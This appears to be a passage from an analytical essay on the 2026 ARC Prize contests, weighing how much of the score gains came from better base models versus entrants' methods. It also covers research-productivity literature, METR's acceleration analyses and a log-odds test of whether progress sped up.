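*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) came close to a controlled comparison by testing three base models on the contest's hardware. The scores are for the semi-private puzzles.

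| Base model | Starting score | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 winner's released model | 28.96% | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | – | 56.67% |

More training on real puzzles and better scheduling raised the score of the 2025 winner's model by only about four points. With Qwen3.8-27B, the two researchers gained 17 points, mostly by changing how the model spent its time. They limited how long it could think, gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a program that they could check against the examples. Switching to Flash-Next added another 13 points, although they first had to remove parts of that model to free enough memory to work on several puzzles at once.

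Another entry suggests that the base model is less decisive than this makes it look. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that also started from Flash-Next, with the same chips and time limit, and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. That is about 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh got from the same model.

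In Frieder's system, several copies of the model work separately, each writing programs to transform the grids and testing them. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system also includes a compressed version of the model, software that reuses earlier calculations, and, in one submission, further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. This fits ARC Prize's claim at the end of 2025 that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on these puzzles.

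ARC Prize also said then that closing the efficiency gap would take science and new ideas. The 2026 winners ran within the same hardware and time limits as the 2025 winner, so they closed much of that gap too. It is harder to say whether this took a new idea, since writing a program and checking it against examples is an old approach to these puzzles.

We can't divide the gain neatly between base models and entrants, because their contributions depend on each other. The 2025 winner's model had a vocabulary of 16 symbols, mostly colours, so it could output a grid but not write a program. Frieder's method needed a model that was already good at programming. Neither entry was Chen's, so they don't show how much of the 91.25% came from his own ideas.

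The ARC-AGI-3 games show more clearly how much a better model contributes. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the result of each batch of moves, checks the prediction, and keeps notes on how the game works. On the public games, the same agent design scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the whole gain came from the new model.

### Entries that borrowed less

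A few entrants built solvers without a large language model. Case and Danger present AlexNot as an experiment in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot has no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, repeatedly keeping and altering the best candidates. Hand-written pattern-matchers for things like movement and counting guide the search.

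AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle, which cost a small fraction of a cent. Case and Danger point out that this is about as good as the top three teams of 2025. But those teams had to solve private puzzles, while anyone can look at the public ones.

AlexNot left enough time within the contest's limits to run the 2025 winner's system as well, and together they scored 31.53%. Case and Danger take this as a sign that the two approaches work better together than alone. But Nguyen and Trinh's four runs of the 2025 model averaged 28.96%, and they found that repeated runs of an identical setup typically varied by about two points, so the 2.6-point gain could be partly luck.

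Small networks trained from scratch are a better test of whether researchers are finding new ideas, because they don't draw on a language model's training. Vakde describes one in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The network trains on the practice puzzles and on the examples from the puzzles it must solve, with the answers hidden. It also learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, which lets it keep the puzzles' rules distinct while sharing what they have in common. It trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

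Others did little better for a long time. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, scored about 8% and won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. In November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reported 8.3% for an improved design of the same size, a gain of half a point after a year.

Then a network with 76 million adjustable numbers, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard, according to Faisal. That is well above the 2025 winner's model on the same kind of puzzle, and it is the best sign in the contest that entrants' own ideas were improving quickly. However, a network trained from scratch can still gain a good deal from a language model that wrote its practice puzzles, and a language model wrote most of the 2025 winner's.

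### Reasons more effort may not help

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort and progress in several industries. In their best-known case, computer chips, the number of components on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that the progress each researcher produces halves about every thirteen years.

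*S* rose 18-fold and *g* stayed the same. If *a* is 1, ideas became 18 times harder to find. If *a* is 1/3, they became only about 2.6 times harder to find, and the rest of the extra effort went into duplicated work. Either way, the extra researchers didn't speed up progress. These were mature fields, though, and people who call concept formation neglected would say that its easy ideas haven't been found yet. That is a fair reply for a subject few people had worked on, but it gets weaker each time a contest on the subject draws many entrants.

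Chu and Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, and found that as a field publishes more papers a year, citations concentrate on work that is already famous. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans think that readers faced with so many papers stop judging each new idea on its merits and rely on well-known ideas instead.

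Citations measure attention and only loosely measure progress, so a field might advance while researchers keep citing the same classics. A contest may also help good new programs get noticed, because a leaderboard ranks them by score and entrants don't have to wait for busy readers to find their work. But researchers then work on whatever the leaderboard measures, as happened with Omniglot, where they took up one of the five tasks and mostly ignored the rest.

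Attention to a test can also raise scores without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a version of Gemini 3 was using the puzzles' colour names in its reasoning, although its instructions contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model must have seen a lot of ARC puzzles in training. ARC Prize believed this exposure was helping models on versions 1 and 2 of the test but couldn't say how much, or whether any company had deliberately trained on the puzzles.

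### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave another reason to doubt that studying concepts will produce machines that have them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision got early results by building in what they knew about the subject, then lost to people who used general methods of search and learning with far more computing power. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

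If Sutton is right, adding a thousand researchers to analyse what a concept is might produce less progress than building a larger computer. More interest could still speed up progress, but mainly by raising money for computing power.

Results from the contests give his view some support. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a precise vocabulary for grid puzzles, including 25 properties for picking out an object and dozens of ways to transform it. They used it to generate 12,000 rules and 95,993 practice puzzles, and checked that simple shortcuts couldn't solve them. But no version of the 2025 model that they trained on these puzzles did better than the one they trained on 1,920 records of real puzzles. Tufa Labs, which was leading the ARC-AGI-3 contest in mid-2026, told ARC Prize that better base models had helped it and that hand-crafted tools had made its system worse.

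However, people made the 30-point difference between the two Flash-Next entries, since both teams had the same chips and the same twelve hours. Frieder's methods were the general kind that Sutton favours, with nothing in them about holes or symmetry, but somebody still had to work out how to combine them. Sutton's rule also applies only in the long run. People wrote AlexNot's concepts by hand, and it is still hard to beat with only a few seconds of computing.

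### Interest that follows success

Even if interest and progress rise together, success may be attracting the interest. The order of events in the ARC contests fits this explanation quite well. An early version of o3 did well on version 1 in December 2024, and the number of papers doubled in 2025. When ARC Prize announced its 2025 results, the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% on version 2, and the number of papers then rose eightfold. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, about six months before ARC Prize announced Chen's result. The contest was still valuable because it showed that a small, open system could do what a large commercial one had already done.

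Better AI also makes it easier to enter the field. Case and Danger acknowledge help from Claude with their code and research, and Frieder's agents run on OpenAI's Codex software. Some of the 708 papers presumably exist because one person with an AI assistant can finish a project that would once have needed a team. If so, the number of papers is partly a result of AI progress as well as a possible cause of it.

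Testing whether interest speeds up progress or follows from it would require a rise in interest unrelated to earlier success. The larger prize in 2026 might have provided one, but the base models improved and a second competition opened that same year, so nobody can isolate the effect of the prize money.

### AI as a source of research effort

The strongest reply to the pessimists is that research effort no longer depends only on how many people are interested. If AI systems can do research, every improvement in AI also increases *S*, and the formula can behave very differently.

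If *b* is again 1, a doubling of the level would halve the rate of progress if effort stayed the same. To keep the rate constant, *S*ᵃ has to double. This means effort must rise eightfold for each doubling of the level if *a* is 1/3, and about 2.8-fold if *a* is 2/3. If AI adds more effort than that, progress accelerates even if nobody new joins the field, and if it adds less, progress still slows, but later than it would have without AI.

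METR, a group that tests AI systems, published two relevant analyses in November 2026. The first, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, concerns time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

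With a constant doubling time, the horizon grows by more hours each month, but many people would call that steady exponential growth and reserve "acceleration" for a doubling time that gets shorter. There is some evidence of that too, since METR's March 2025 estimate was longer, at about seven months. Part of the difference may come from changes in the tasks between the two estimates.

The second analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used figures OpenAI had released on how well its models predict the company's own code before any further training. "Loss" measures the error in those predictions. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Each further improvement usually needs several times as much computing power, so one would expect the decline to slow.

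This is better evidence of acceleration because it compares two speeds on one measure, but it doesn't show the cause. OpenAI might have had more computing power, better data or a good idea from a person, and AI researchers might have contributed to any of these. Neither analysis measures concept formation. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a system could get much better at finishing a day's programming without getting better at inventing categories. It would still be a more useful assistant to anyone trying to build a system that can invent them.

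### How to test for acceleration

Telling whether progress sped up takes at least three comparable scores from different dates, because two give only one speed. The ARC Prize contests provide only two, since the winners scored 24.03% and then 91.25% on version 2, but the 2024 contest used version 1. That rise is large, but it doesn't establish whether progress was faster than in the year before.

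Percentages also have a ceiling. Going from 50% to 59% and going from 90% to 99% are both gains of nine points, yet the first removes fewer than a fifth of the failures and the second removes nine tenths of them. A common remedy is to convert a score *p* to its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In log-odds, the first gain is 0.36 and the second is 2.40. This assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equally hard. That is only a convention, but it stops progress from seeming to slow down just because scores are near 100%.

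The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 scores on the semi-private games make a good exercise. Zeng and colleagues report the March score and Sol's, ARC Prize reports Astra's, and Faisal reports Fable 5.2's.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Standard | 0.51% | −5.27 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% | −2.47 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | −0.84 |
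| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | 0.52 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 6.91 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% | 1.46 |

Sol's 7.78% and Astra's 99.9% can't be validly compared, because the harness changed. If they could, log-odds would have risen by 0.70 a month from March to July and by 4.69 a month from July to September, making progress almost seven times as fast.

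With Astra's Standard score of 62.7% instead, the second speed falls to 1.50 a month. That still looks like a doubling, but Sol wasn't the best model in July. If we take the best Standard score in each month, Opus 5 replaces Sol, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. Log-odds rose by 1.11 a month up to July, 0.68 a month up to September, and 0.47 a month up to November.

This last comparison is the fairest of the three because it keeps the harness and the type of game the same, but it is weak evidence too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out between March and July, both scored below 1%. Most of the early gain therefore came in one late jump, so the speeds depend heavily on which months one picks.

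Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum in the Standard harness also increased Astra's log-odds by 0.98, slightly more than the whole gain from September to November. The squared scoring rule distorts the early figures too, because halving the number of moves quadruples a very low score, which adds about 1.4 to its log-odds.

The 2026 scores are good evidence of very fast progress at working out unfamiliar games, but they don't establish that progress accelerated. A better test would be to run the leading models of March, July, September and November, with the same harness and budget, on a new kind of game that none of them could have been trained on.
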